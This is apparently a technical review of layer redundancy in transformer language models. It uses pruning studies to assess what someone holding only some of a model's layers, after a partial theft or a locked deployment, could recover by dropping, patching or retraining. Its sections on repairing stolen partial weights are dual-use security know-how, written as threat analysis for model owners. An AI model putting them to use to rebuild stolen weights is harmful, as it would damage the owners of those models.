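# Transformer layer redundancy and what it implies for partial weight theft

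## What it means to hold only some of a model's layers

Layer redundancy is the tendency of a trained transformer language model to keep working, with a modest measured loss in performance, after some of its layers are removed. Engineers study it mostly because a model with fewer layers is cheaper to run. It also matters for keeping a model's weights secret. A large model is often split across several machines, which sometimes belong to people who have no reason to trust each other, so one party can end up with some of the layers and no way to get the rest. How useful those layers are to that party depends on how much the missing layers contributed.

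### The stack, and how to skip part of it

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An input embedding first turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then modifies these vectors in sequence. After the last layer, an output projection turns the last token's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. To write a text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the computation again.

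A layer is one transformer block. It has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Write h_0 for the vectors that come out of the embedding and h_l for the vectors after layer l. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, slightly renumbered, a layer does this:

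a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_(l-1)))

m_l = FeedForward_l(Norm(h_(l-1) + a_l))

h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

Norm only rescales each vector to a standard size. If f_l stands for everything the layer computes, that is a_l + m_l, the three lines shrink to one:

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, a vector that runs through the stack and has the same length at every depth. Because the length is constant, a layer can be skipped by setting f_l to zero, so that h_l = h_(l-1) and layer l+1 receives what layer l would have received. The program runs without an error, regardless of the quality of the text it produces.

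Take a model with four layers whose holder lacks the second and third. The intact model computes

h_4 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + f_3(h_2) + f_4(h_3)

and the incomplete one computes

h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_4(h_1).

The sum is now missing two terms, and layer 4 receives h_1 although it was trained on h_3. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) calls this a mismatch and points out that one should generally expect it to do a lot of harm, because the altered input affects every later layer.

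The embedding and the output projection, by contrast, cannot be skipped, because they translate between tokens and vectors. A person who lacks them cannot run the model, however many layers they have. But these two components are usually a small part of a large model. In BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, they make up less than 3% of the weights, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023).

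### Measuring what is lost

The most common measure of damage is perplexity. An evaluator runs the model over a text of N tokens, notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token_i | all tokens before it) ).

The expression inside the brackets is the average loss per token, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. A model with no information about the text, spreading its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would have a perplexity of 100,000. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so each doubling of perplexity corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.69 per token. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, warn that perplexities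 are hard to compare between models that cut text into tokens differently. The safe comparison is between a damaged model and its original, on the same text.

Perplexity is sensitive to small damage, but it is hard to tell from a given rise how much less useful the model has become. Researchers use benchmarks to measure that, and when layers are missing, the results depend heavily on the kind of benchmark.

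In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model only ranks answers that the test supplies and never has to write one itself. Biderman and colleagues describe how the software attaches each candidate answer to the question, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens, and counts the answer with the highest total as the model's choice, sometimes after correcting for length. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, gives the example of a school science question that asks what the Earth's core is mainly composed of and offers basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The model only has to score "iron" above the other three words, which it would do by chance one time in four.

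In a generative benchmark, the model has to write out a correct answer token by token. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use both generative and non-generative benchmarks and treat them as making substantially different demands on a model. Their generative tests include GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and HumanEval+, which asks for programs, and random output almost never solves either.

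| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Choices | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Pick answers to questions in 57 subjects | 4 | 25% |
| ARC | Pick answers to school science questions | 4, with a few exceptions | about 25% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the best continuation of a passage | 4 | 25% |
| PIQA | Pick the better way to reach an everyday goal | 2 | 50% |
| WinoGrande | Pick what fills a blank in a sentence | 2 | 50% |
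| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 2 | 50% |
| GSM8K | Work out a word problem in writing | none | about 0% |
| HumanEval+ | Write a working program | none | about 0% |

The guessing score is easy to forget when a paper reports what share of its original score a damaged model "retains". Suppose a model falls from 80% to 40% on a four-choice test. It has retained half its score, but random guessing would earn 25% on average. The original model scored 55 points above guessing and the damaged one scores 15 above, so it has kept only 27% of that margin. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a similar correction for the company's public ranking of models, in which guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. The correction does not change scores on generative tests.

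### How a party comes to hold part of a model

Volunteer computing is one way someone can come to hold only some of a model's layers. A model too large for one machine can run on several if each holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism and call each block a stage. Borzunov and colleagues built a system named Petals that works this way, with volunteers' servers holding the blocks and the user's computer holding little more than the embeddings. *Parallax* (2025) describes a newer system that also runs models on volunteers' machines. Both systems were built around models whose weights anyone can download, so volunteers can download the layers they don't have.

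When volunteers train a new model together, however, there is a motive to keep its weights secret. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that contributors will supply computing power on a large scale only for a share in the finished model, and that the share is worthless if somebody can take the complete weights and serve them more cheaply from an ordinary data centre. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report a collaborative run in which 330 contributing machines trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. They split the model into seven stages, and each participant held only one. A patient participant might still leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent this with weights that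 keep changing.

The second route is a sale. A hospital, for example, may want to run and adapt a commercial model on its own computers because the law forbids it to send patient data elsewhere, but the vendor does not want to hand over a complete copy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, study a compromise in which the vendor delivers most layers openly and locks a few inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the machine's owner cannot read. Locking the entire model would make it far too slow. The vendor could also keep those few layers on its own server and have the customer's machine call them over the network. Huang and colleagues assume that a dishonest customer knows the design of the locked layers but not their weights, can put any question to the working model, and can see the vectors that come out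 of the locked part.

In the third case, an intruder is copying a model's weight files over a network when the owner notices and cuts the connection. The owner may have time to notice, because a model the size of BLOOM takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and copying that much at 100 megabits per second would take nearly eight hours. Which parts of the model the intruder gets depends on how the owner divided the weights among the files and the order in which the files were copied. If the files follow the order of the layers, the intruder probably has an unbroken block of layers from the bottom of the stack and is missing the top ones.

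Someone who holds only some of a model's layers starts with real weights, unlike the attacker usually pictured in model theft. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has no weights, sends prompts to a model through its public interface and trains a substitute on the replies. If the partly held model also has a public interface, the holder can combine the layers they have with replies collected this way.

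The three situations differ in who settles which layers are missing. The vendor chooses deliberately and can lock the layers that hurt most. In a volunteer network the software assigns the stages, and in an interrupted theft it comes down to file order and timing. In none of them does the holder get to choose freely. (Data centres also split models in another way, tensor parallelism, where every machine has a slice of every layer. Someone who copied one such machine would have no complete layer at all, which is a separate problem.)

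### What the holder can do about the gap

The simplest response is dropping, which means running the model with the missing layers skipped and not replaced. It requires no data, training or access to the original model. In the four-layer example above, dropping connects layer 1 directly to layer 4.

A linear patch requires more of the holder. It is a matrix that stands in for the missing layers and is fitted without gradient training. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version from an earlier method called ReplaceMe. Suppose layers a to b are missing. Someone runs the intact model on sample text and records three vectors for each token: m, the output of the feed-forward part of layer a−1, the last layer before the gap; y, the residual stream just before that output is added; and h_b, the residual stream just after the gap. Least squares, with a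 small penalty on large entries, then gives a matrix T that makes y + mT close to h_b. In the shortened model, layer a−1 outputs y + mT instead of y + m, which approximates the residual stream after the gap. T merges into weights that layer a−1 already has, so the patched model is no bigger than one with the layers simply dropped. Su and colleagues fit their patches on only 128 sequences of text. The patch needs a layer before the gap to attach to, so it cannot repair a gap that begins at the first layer.

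The text is easy to get, but h_b is hard for an outsider to get because only a run of the intact model produces it. An engineer who is shortening their own model can compute it directly. A customer with locked layers can get it almost as easily by observing the vectors that enter and leave the locked part, provided that some open layers come before it. Two volunteers whose blocks lie on either side of a third could pool the vectors they see, if both had processed the same text. The interrupted thief has no such vectors unless they also recorded the model while it was running.

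Retraining, which some papers call healing, means further gradient training after layers have been lost. The holder can train the shortened model as it is, or fill the gap with new, randomly initialized layers and train those. Both approaches require data and computing power, in amounts that vary widely. Gromov and colleagues used 164 or 328 million tokens of public web text and trained only a small set of added weights, which let them run each experiment on a single GPU. A thief could use the same method. Shrestha and colleagues train their shortened models on answers written by the intact model, so a thief using their method would need to be able to query the original.

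People who wanted a cheaper model developed nearly all of these techniques. They had the whole model, chose which layers to remove, and could check each attempt against the original. Their experiments directly show what a model can lose when its owner chooses the cuts. Except in the few studies that withheld layers on purpose, we can only infer from these results what an outsider could do with an incomplete copy.

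Someone who holds only some of a model's layers needs to know whether the model still works without the withheld ones and, if it doesn't, whether a patch or some retraining can make up for them at a cost well below training a new model. The owner has to decide how many layers to keep secret, and which ones, so that the rest are of little use to anyone else.

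## Why a transformer still works when layers are missing

Dropping layers 2 and 3 from the four-layer example gives layer 4 an input unlike any it had in training. In a large model, this usually does much less harm than expected, because the residual stream still passes the earlier layers' output to the later ones, and most layers change it only a little.

### What the next layer receives

When someone skips layer l, the input to layer l+1 lacks only one update, f_l(h_(l-1)). The vector still contains everything the embedding and earlier layers added, in the form layer l+1 normally works with. In a network without residual addition, each layer's output replaces its input, so nothing carries the earlier result past a missing layer.

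*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts an earlier finding that image-recognition networks tolerated deleted layers only if they had residual connections. The paper also reports the same test on a transformer, with one layer deleted at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

How well a transformer tolerates a missing layer depends on how large the layer's update f_l is compared with the stream. Norm rescales the stream before it reaches the attention and feed-forward parts, so their outputs depend on its direction. A missing update does little harm if it would have turned the stream by only a few degrees.

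### Why late updates are small

Most current language models give each attention and feed-forward part a normalised copy of the residual stream, a design called pre-norm or Pre-LN. Both parts therefore receive vectors of a standard size and tend to produce updates of a similar size at every depth. The stream itself is not rescaled between layers, so it keeps growing as these updates are added.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest version of the calculation. Suppose that the embedding and all the updates are independent random vectors of length 1. In a space of several thousand dimensions such vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

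‖h_(l-1)‖² ≈ ‖h_0‖² + ‖f_1‖² + … + ‖f_(l-1)‖² = l

The stream that enters layer l has length √l, and the layer adds a vector of length 1, so the relative update is 1/√l. Dropping the layer rotates the next layer's input by arctan(1/√l).

| Layer dropped | Length of the stream entering it | Relative update | Turn in the next layer's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45° |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 27° |
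| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 7° |

The same arithmetic applies to a block of consecutive layers. Layers 57 to 64 together add a vector of length √8, about 2.8, to a stream of length √57, about 7.5. Dropping all eight changes the stream's direction by about 21°, which is less than dropping layer 4 alone does.

Training could cancel this effect by giving late layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most developers train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

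Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, work out a more general version. Write σ_l² for the variance of the numbers in the stream that enters layer l. Up to constant factors, they find

σ_l² = σ_1² × (1 + 1/σ_1) × (1 + 1/σ_2) × … × (1 + 1/σ_(l-1)),

which grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. The example with vectors of length 1 is the slowest case. They then look at how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input. For either part of a layer, the derivative is

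I + (derivative of the part with respect to its normalised input) × (derivative of Norm),

where I is the identity matrix. Norm divides by σ, so its derivative shrinks as σ grows, and the whole expression approaches I. A deep layer then passes its input on almost unchanged. It also follows that an error of a given size in the stream, such as a missing update, has less and less effect on what the layers above compute.

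The derivation assumes that inputs and weights are independent and normally distributed, which is not true of a trained model, so the measurements are stronger evidence. Sun, Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3, DeepSeek and Llama 2 models without retraining and scored the results on MMLU. Removing any one of many layers beyond the 18th made little difference to the score. However, MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a model can lose some ability without its score falling much. The researchers also measured the angular distance between the streams at different depths, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 0.5 means a right angle. In DeepSeek-7B, the distance between neighbouring layers fell below 0.2, or 36°, after the 18th layer. Nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B were also below 0.2, and in the final third of Llama 2 13B the distance was close to zero.

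The best evidence that normalisation is responsible comes from models that normalise after adding the update (post-norm). In these models, each layer scales the residual stream back to a standard size, which shrinks older contributions and leaves the newest one large. Removing late layers from BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, did serious damage, while removing early ones did little. Sun, Song and colleagues then trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation. Late layers again mattered more than early ones in the post-norm model, and the opposite was true in the pre-norm model.

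Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of the normalization step in layer l by 1/√l. In a model with 130 million parameters, it kept the variance at the last layer to about 25, compared with 175 under ordinary pre-norm. In a model with a billion parameters, it lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71. Removing deep layers from a small model also did more harm when the model had been trained with the scaling. But Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results with longer training in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*. The method brought small gains at 360 million parameters and none overall in ordinary language modelling at 1.7 billion. Performance also peaked at an earlier layer in both models than in the standard ones, so it is doubtful that the scaling reliably makes late layers matter.

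### Deleting, swapping and shuffling layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers, or swapped them with a neighbour, in five families of models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each altered model on a million tokens of text and compared its predictions with those of the intact model. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which counts only the token a model ranks first. The middle layers were the most robust, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

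Even the upper end of that range is a noticeable loss for a model that generates text. If a damaged model's first choice differs from the original's once in twenty tokens, a 100-token paragraph has about five places where its text could diverge from the original's, and each changed token becomes part of the input for every later token.

Swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one, so a layer evidently contributes something useful even when it runs in the wrong place. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested much larger changes. They left the first and last few layers of Llama 2 7B alone and changed how the layers between them ran, without retraining. They measured performance by the median score over five benchmarks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

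Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one was by far the most harmful change, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. Skipping the middle layers did less harm. Running them in parallel on the same input and averaging their outputs worked better than skipping them. Reversing their order worked better still, and a random order beat the reverse. The best variant ran the layers in parallel and fed the average back through them three times. BERT-Large showed broadly the same pattern.

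The middle layers thus seem to share a common format for the stream while doing different work on it. Sun, Pickett and colleagues compared streams at different depths in Llama 2 13B and found that the middle layers formed one large group of similar vectors, separate from the first few layers and the last one or two, which supports the idea of a common format. The failure of the copies supports the idea that the layers do different work. It also suggests that someone with a gap in the middle of a stolen model would probably get better results by leaving it empty than by filling it with copies of a layer they have.

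Performance on mathematical and reasoning tests declined fastest under most of these changes. For example, running layers in parallel degraded performance gradually on most benchmarks but much more on the math word problems of GSM8K. Sun, Pickett and colleagues take this to mean that such tasks rely more on layers running in sequence.

Csordás and colleagues studied a larger model, the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten problems from GSM8K. They first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the stream. The simple calculation above predicts that this ratio will decline steadily, but it stayed fairly constant through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Growth of the stream therefore cannot fully explain the pattern, and something about the layers' work must also change around the middle of the model.

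To find out what, they skipped one layer, s, and measured how much the update of each later layer l changed:

‖(change made by l normally) − (change made by l without s)‖ / ‖change made by l normally‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates made by later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them only weakly. These effects are the largest values over all tokens and problems, so a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. When a layer was skipped only for the earlier tokens of a text, skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, except for some layers at the very top.

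The layers in the second half still mattered about as much as the early ones for the token being predicted. They appear to adjust the next token's probabilities, each largely independently of the others, using information gathered by the first half. Someone missing some of these late layers would still have a model that follows the text, but it would predict each next token less accurately.

### Refinement, overlapping paths or wasted depth

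Researchers disagree about why trained models end up like this, and their explanations imply different things about a gap.

One view is that the layers refine a single answer in many small steps. Removing one layer would then skip one step, and removing a contiguous block would skip many steps in a row. Deeper models should take smaller steps and so depend less on any one layer. Csordás and colleagues found support for this by fitting linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. But if each layer refines the previous layer's result, their order should matter, which makes it hard to explain why a model works as well as it does with its middle layers randomly shuffled.

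A second explanation treats the network as many overlapping paths. With two layers,

h_2 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)),

and a signal can go through both layers, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. With n layers there are 2^n. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) proposed this for image networks. Deleting 10 of a network's 54 blocks leaves 2^44 of its 2^54 paths, about one in a thousand, and yet the error rose only gradually.

 

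The damage stays small because the paths that matter are short. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that in a 110-layer image network, most of the training signal came through paths of only 10 to 34 layers. A path that uses 10 of that network's 54 blocks has an 81% chance of surviving if one block is deleted at random. If transformers work this way, damage should grow smoothly with the number of missing layers and depend little on which of the middle layers are missing.

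Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared these two views with a third, that each layer builds more abstract features from those below it. If so, simple inputs should need fewer layers than hard ones, but in the 24-layer Pythia-410m the middle layers turned the stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn per middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, which fits both refinement and overlapping paths. Smooth refinement should also make neighbouring updates point in similar directions, but they were only weakly correlated. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers act like an ensemble, in which similar layers make different errors that partly cancel.

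They also fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly as one over the number of layers. The formula describes models trained at each depth. A model that loses half its layers after training has had no chance to adapt, so it will probably do worse than the formula predicts.

The third explanation, argued by Sun, Song and colleagues, is that training fails to use much of the depth. If so, dropping late layers should do little harm, but a different way of training should make them matter. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 12 to 32 layers and replaced each layer in turn with the best-fitting linear map. They counted a layer as effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model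 passed, but only 18 of the 32 in the deepest did. The paper's text gives lower shares, 75% and 53%, so the exact counts are uncertain. A layer that fails the test may still be worth having, because a 10% higher loss in the 32-layer model means a perplexity about 30% higher.

Kapl and colleagues tested this more directly by starting with a shallow model and repeatedly inserting new layers in the middle during training. In the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter models, skipping late layers hurt predictions substantially more than in a model trained at full depth from the start. On a test of simple variable assignments, the standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. At least some redundancy therefore comes from the training method, and a model's owner could in principle reduce it.

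Wasted depth cannot be the whole explanation, however. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that ordinary pre-norm models kept improving with added layers up to 256 and got worse only at 512, so the late layers of a model with several dozen layers probably do something useful, even if each does little. The explanations are also compatible, because training that gives layers little reason to specialise may produce layers that make small, overlapping corrections.

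### Why the ends are different

The first layer is an exception because little of the stream's original content survives it. Liu and colleagues found that it turns the stream by nearly 90°, far more than the 45° in the simple calculation. Its update can do that only by swamping or cancelling most of the embedding. If the first layer is skipped, the second receives a raw embedding, which looks almost nothing like its usual input, and the mismatch affects every later layer. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and suggest that the next few layers join fragments of words and names into larger units that the rest of the model relies on.

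The last layers also make large changes, and in Pythia-410m the final one turned the stream by nearly 90°. Lad and colleagues found many neurons in the last layers that lower the probability of particular tokens, and they suggest that these layers sharpen the final prediction. No later layer can correct an error made here. Losing the last layers still usually does less damage than losing the first ones, because the earlier layers have already gathered the information and formed a rough prediction. The damage also varies between models. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

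Sun, Song and colleagues may have seen so little damage from removing late layers because a model can still give the right one of four answers the highest probability when its probabilities are less sharp.

### Newer models and mixtures of experts

Larger models do not seem to use a greater share of their layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share stays roughly constant as models grow, and that neither training on long chains of reasoning nor harder tasks raise it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) partly disagrees about harder tasks. It found that, after fine-tuning, the layer at which GPT-2 and Pythia models begin to combine information adapts somewhat to difficulty. If the share is constant, a model with more layers has more to spare, which fits Sun, Song and colleagues' finding that more layers can be removed from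 larger models without a significant drop in performance.

However, the middle layers are not all interchangeable. *KnapSpec* (2026) describes a method that speeds up a model by skipping some attention and feed-forward parts to draft text, which the full model then checks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method almost never skipped parts of layers 14 to 17, which are in the middle of the model's 32 layers. The pattern was different in Qwen3-8B. The method also takes speed into account, so its choices don't measure importance alone, but they are a reason to test each model separately.

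Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Muhtar and colleagues compared two such models with ordinary ones that use the same number of parameters per token. The mixtures had three to six times lower variance at the last layer, and in the larger pair, 94% of the mixture's layers were effective, compared with 81% of the ordinary model's. This suggests that missing layers might harm a mixture of experts more, though the models were small and trained for the study.

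Evidence from released models is less direct, because the studies remove only experts and leave attention in place. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of the eight experts active for each token in OLMoE, an open model, in one layer at a time. Among the first ten layers, removing seven experts from any tested layer raised the loss by less than 0.083, or about 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, removing just two raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, or about 54% in perplexity. A Qwen model in the same study had no such weak point at the end. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a 40-layer model, where the first 30 layers were fragile and the last ten were much more tolerant. The owner of a mixture-of-experts model therefore cannot safely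 assume that its most important layers are in the same place as another model's.

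## How much can be removed when the remover chooses the layers

Engineers can choose to remove the layers that matter least, so their experiments show roughly the best performance a model can keep after losing a given number of layers. Many of these experiments use Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023, so its results are the easiest to compare across papers.

### Skipping one layer of Llama-2-7B

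*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) tested 31 of the model's 32 layers by skipping each one individually and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text, where the intact model scores 5.47. Skipping any one of 21 layers raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Skipping layer 12, counting from 0, had the smallest effect, an increase of 0.22, while skipping layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic.

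In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the last layer, and perplexity on passages from books rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Almost all of the increase came from losing the feed-forward part. Removing that part alone gave 12.35, while removing only the attention part gave 7.65. They suspect that this feed-forward part in effect belongs to the output projection. They also took a quantised copy of the model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and removed the layer that changed the residual stream's direction least.

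| Layer skipped (counting from 0) | Intact perplexity | Perplexity without it | Rise | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5.47 | catastrophic | – | – |
| 12, the cheapest | 5.47 | 5.69 | 4% | – |
| Any one of 21 layers | 5.47 | below 5.97 | below 9% | – |
| The layer that turns the stream least (quantised copy) | 8.03 | 8.37 | 4% | 43.2% → 42.9% |
| 31, the last | 7.60 | 13.37 | 76% | – |

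The three figures for the intact model differ because the test texts and copies of the model differ, so only the relative rises are comparable. The small change in MMLU may also be misleading. *Llama SLayer 8B*, a 2024 paper that dropped single layers from the same model, used only multiple-choice tests because the altered models scored zero on GSM8K and HumanEval.

In GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers, *No Free Swap* (2026) found that removing one layer raised perplexity by 5 to 6.5% and that removing several raised it by more than the sum of the individual increases. The same seems to hold for Llama-2-7B. Removing any one of 21 of its layers raises perplexity by at most 9%. If eight removals each raised it by 9%, compounding would take perplexity from 5.47 to about 11. Basu and colleagues removed eight layers, mostly middle layers from this group, and got 14.6.

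### Four ways to choose

The methods that later papers compare themselves with mostly date from 2024. Men and colleagues rank layers by block influence, which measures how far a layer turns the residual stream:

BI_l = 1 − average of [ h_(l-1) · h_l / (‖h_(l-1)‖ ‖h_l‖) ]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the stream before and after layer l, averaged over all tokens in a sample of text. A block influence of 0 means that the layer leaves the stream's direction unchanged, and 1 means that it turns the stream by a right angle. *FoldGPT* (2024) found cosines above 0.9 for most intermediate layers, which corresponds to a block influence below 0.1 and a turn of less than 26°. The engineer runs the sample through the model once and removes as many layers as needed, starting with the lowest block influence. This takes little compute, but it scores each layer with all the others still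 present.

Gromov and colleagues score a contiguous block instead. For a block of n layers that starts just after layer l, they compute the angular distance

d(l, n) = (1/π) × arccos[ h_l · h_(l+n) / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_(l+n)‖) ]

at the last token of each sample text, because only that token's vector depends on the whole text. They average over the samples, try every starting point and remove the block with the smallest distance. They expected one large gap to do less harm than several small ones, since each gap gives the layer above it an unfamiliar input. Later experiments, described below, mostly contradict this.

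Neither score looks at the model's predictions. *SLEB* (2024) does, and removes layers greedily. If R is the set of layers already gone, the next one to go is

j* = the layer j that gives the lowest Loss(model without R and j)

on a small calibration text. The procedure tries each remaining layer, removes the best candidate and starts again with the shortened model. Removing eight of 32 layers this way takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 trial runs. The repeated scoring accounts for the layers already gone, but a greedy search can still miss a pair of layers that would be cheap to remove together.

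Men and colleagues describe a fourth method, LaCo, as gradually merging similar layers from the deep end of the model towards the shallow end, with a threshold that keeps it from merging too many. With about 27% of its parameters removed, Llama-2-7B scored 26.5% on MMLU under LaCo, which is close to guessing, and 44.0% under ShortGPT. LaCo did better on XSum, which tests written summaries, scoring 15.6 to ShortGPT's 0.7. The intact model scored 19.4.

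Later researchers improved on merging. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, fuse runs of similar layers from the top down. With 35% of Vicuna-7B pruned, they report an average gain of about 1.7% over an existing method. *GradPruner* (2026) adds the weights of each removed layer to the kept layer before it, because simply removing more than 30% of the layers lowered accuracy too much.

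Merging has little bearing on partial theft because it requires the weights of the layers it removes, which the thief lacks. The more relevant risk for an owner is that a merged model leaks and carries some of the content of layers the owner believed were secret.

### The plateau and the sudden fall

Gromov and colleagues applied their block method to seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. They measured accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ, and next-token loss on C4, a large collection of public web text. As they removed longer blocks, MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing.

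| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapses | In layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 45–55% | 14–18 of 32, up to 36–44 of 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | about 11 of 32 |
| Phi-2 | 25% | 8 of 32 |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 20% | about 6 of 32, or 8 of 40 |

The paper's best-known claim, that a model can lose up to half its layers, therefore applies only to the Llama 2 family. Scores on BoolQ also held steady before falling, although retraining mattered more there. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag started to fall as soon as layers were removed.

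Gromov and colleagues did the light retraining described earlier with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains weights added to the model. They stored the shortened model in 4-bit precision, put the added weights in its feed-forward parts, and trained for 5,000 steps of 16 text sequences each. Retraining improved MMLU scores only modestly, and they now collapsed after a slightly larger share of the layers was removed.

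Retraining changed the loss much more than it changed the benchmark scores. Without retraining, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where the benchmark scores collapsed. After retraining, the loss rose slowly and roughly in proportion to the number of missing layers. In Llama 2 70B it kept rising smoothly until at least 80% of the layers were gone, long after MMLU accuracy had collapsed. A retrained model can predict ordinary web text fairly well while scoring no better than chance on exam questions. Gromov and colleagues do not settle why.

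Part of this recovery may come from adaptation to C4 text, since the retraining used C4 and the loss was measured on other C4 texts. *No Free Swap* tried to separate this adaptation from repair of the damage in Qwen3-8B. After correction for adaptation, 200 steps of LoRA training recovered 48 to 60% of the perplexity increase caused by the missing layers.

In another experiment, which resembles an interrupted theft, Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers in order, sparing only the last one. An outsider could follow this rule because it doesn't require running the intact model. Without retraining, the pruned model performed badly, and its loss rose quickly even after small cuts. With retraining, the results nearly matched those from removing carefully chosen blocks. They conclude that retraining mainly repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and teaches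 the model little that is new.

This comparison is optimistic because a thief who copied files from the bottom up would probably also lack the last layer. In nearly all of the seven models, blocks that included the last layer had the largest or almost the largest angular distance, and Gromov and colleagues advise never dropping that layer.

### Three to twelve layers missing from Llama-2-7B

Men and colleagues removed layers one after another from the quantised copy of Llama-2-7B, in order of block influence and without retraining.

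| Layers removed | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (intact) | 8.03 | 43.2% |
| 3 | 9.44 | 42.3% |
| 5 | 11.42 | 43.2% |
| 8 | 22.29 | 41.7% |
| 9 | 40.78 | 43.4% |

Removing nine layers multiplied perplexity by five but did not lower the MMLU score. A thief who tested an incomplete model only on MMLU would conclude that the missing layers were worthless.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, went up to 12 layers and compared several methods under the same conditions. Their own method estimates each layer's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one member adds to a group. For layer i it is

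φ_i ≈ average over random sets S of [ u(S with i) − u(S without i) ],

where u(S) is the performance of a model that keeps only the layers in S. Measuring enough sets directly would take too long, so they tested 8,000 and trained a small network to predict the rest. The entire calculation took about half an hour on one GPU.

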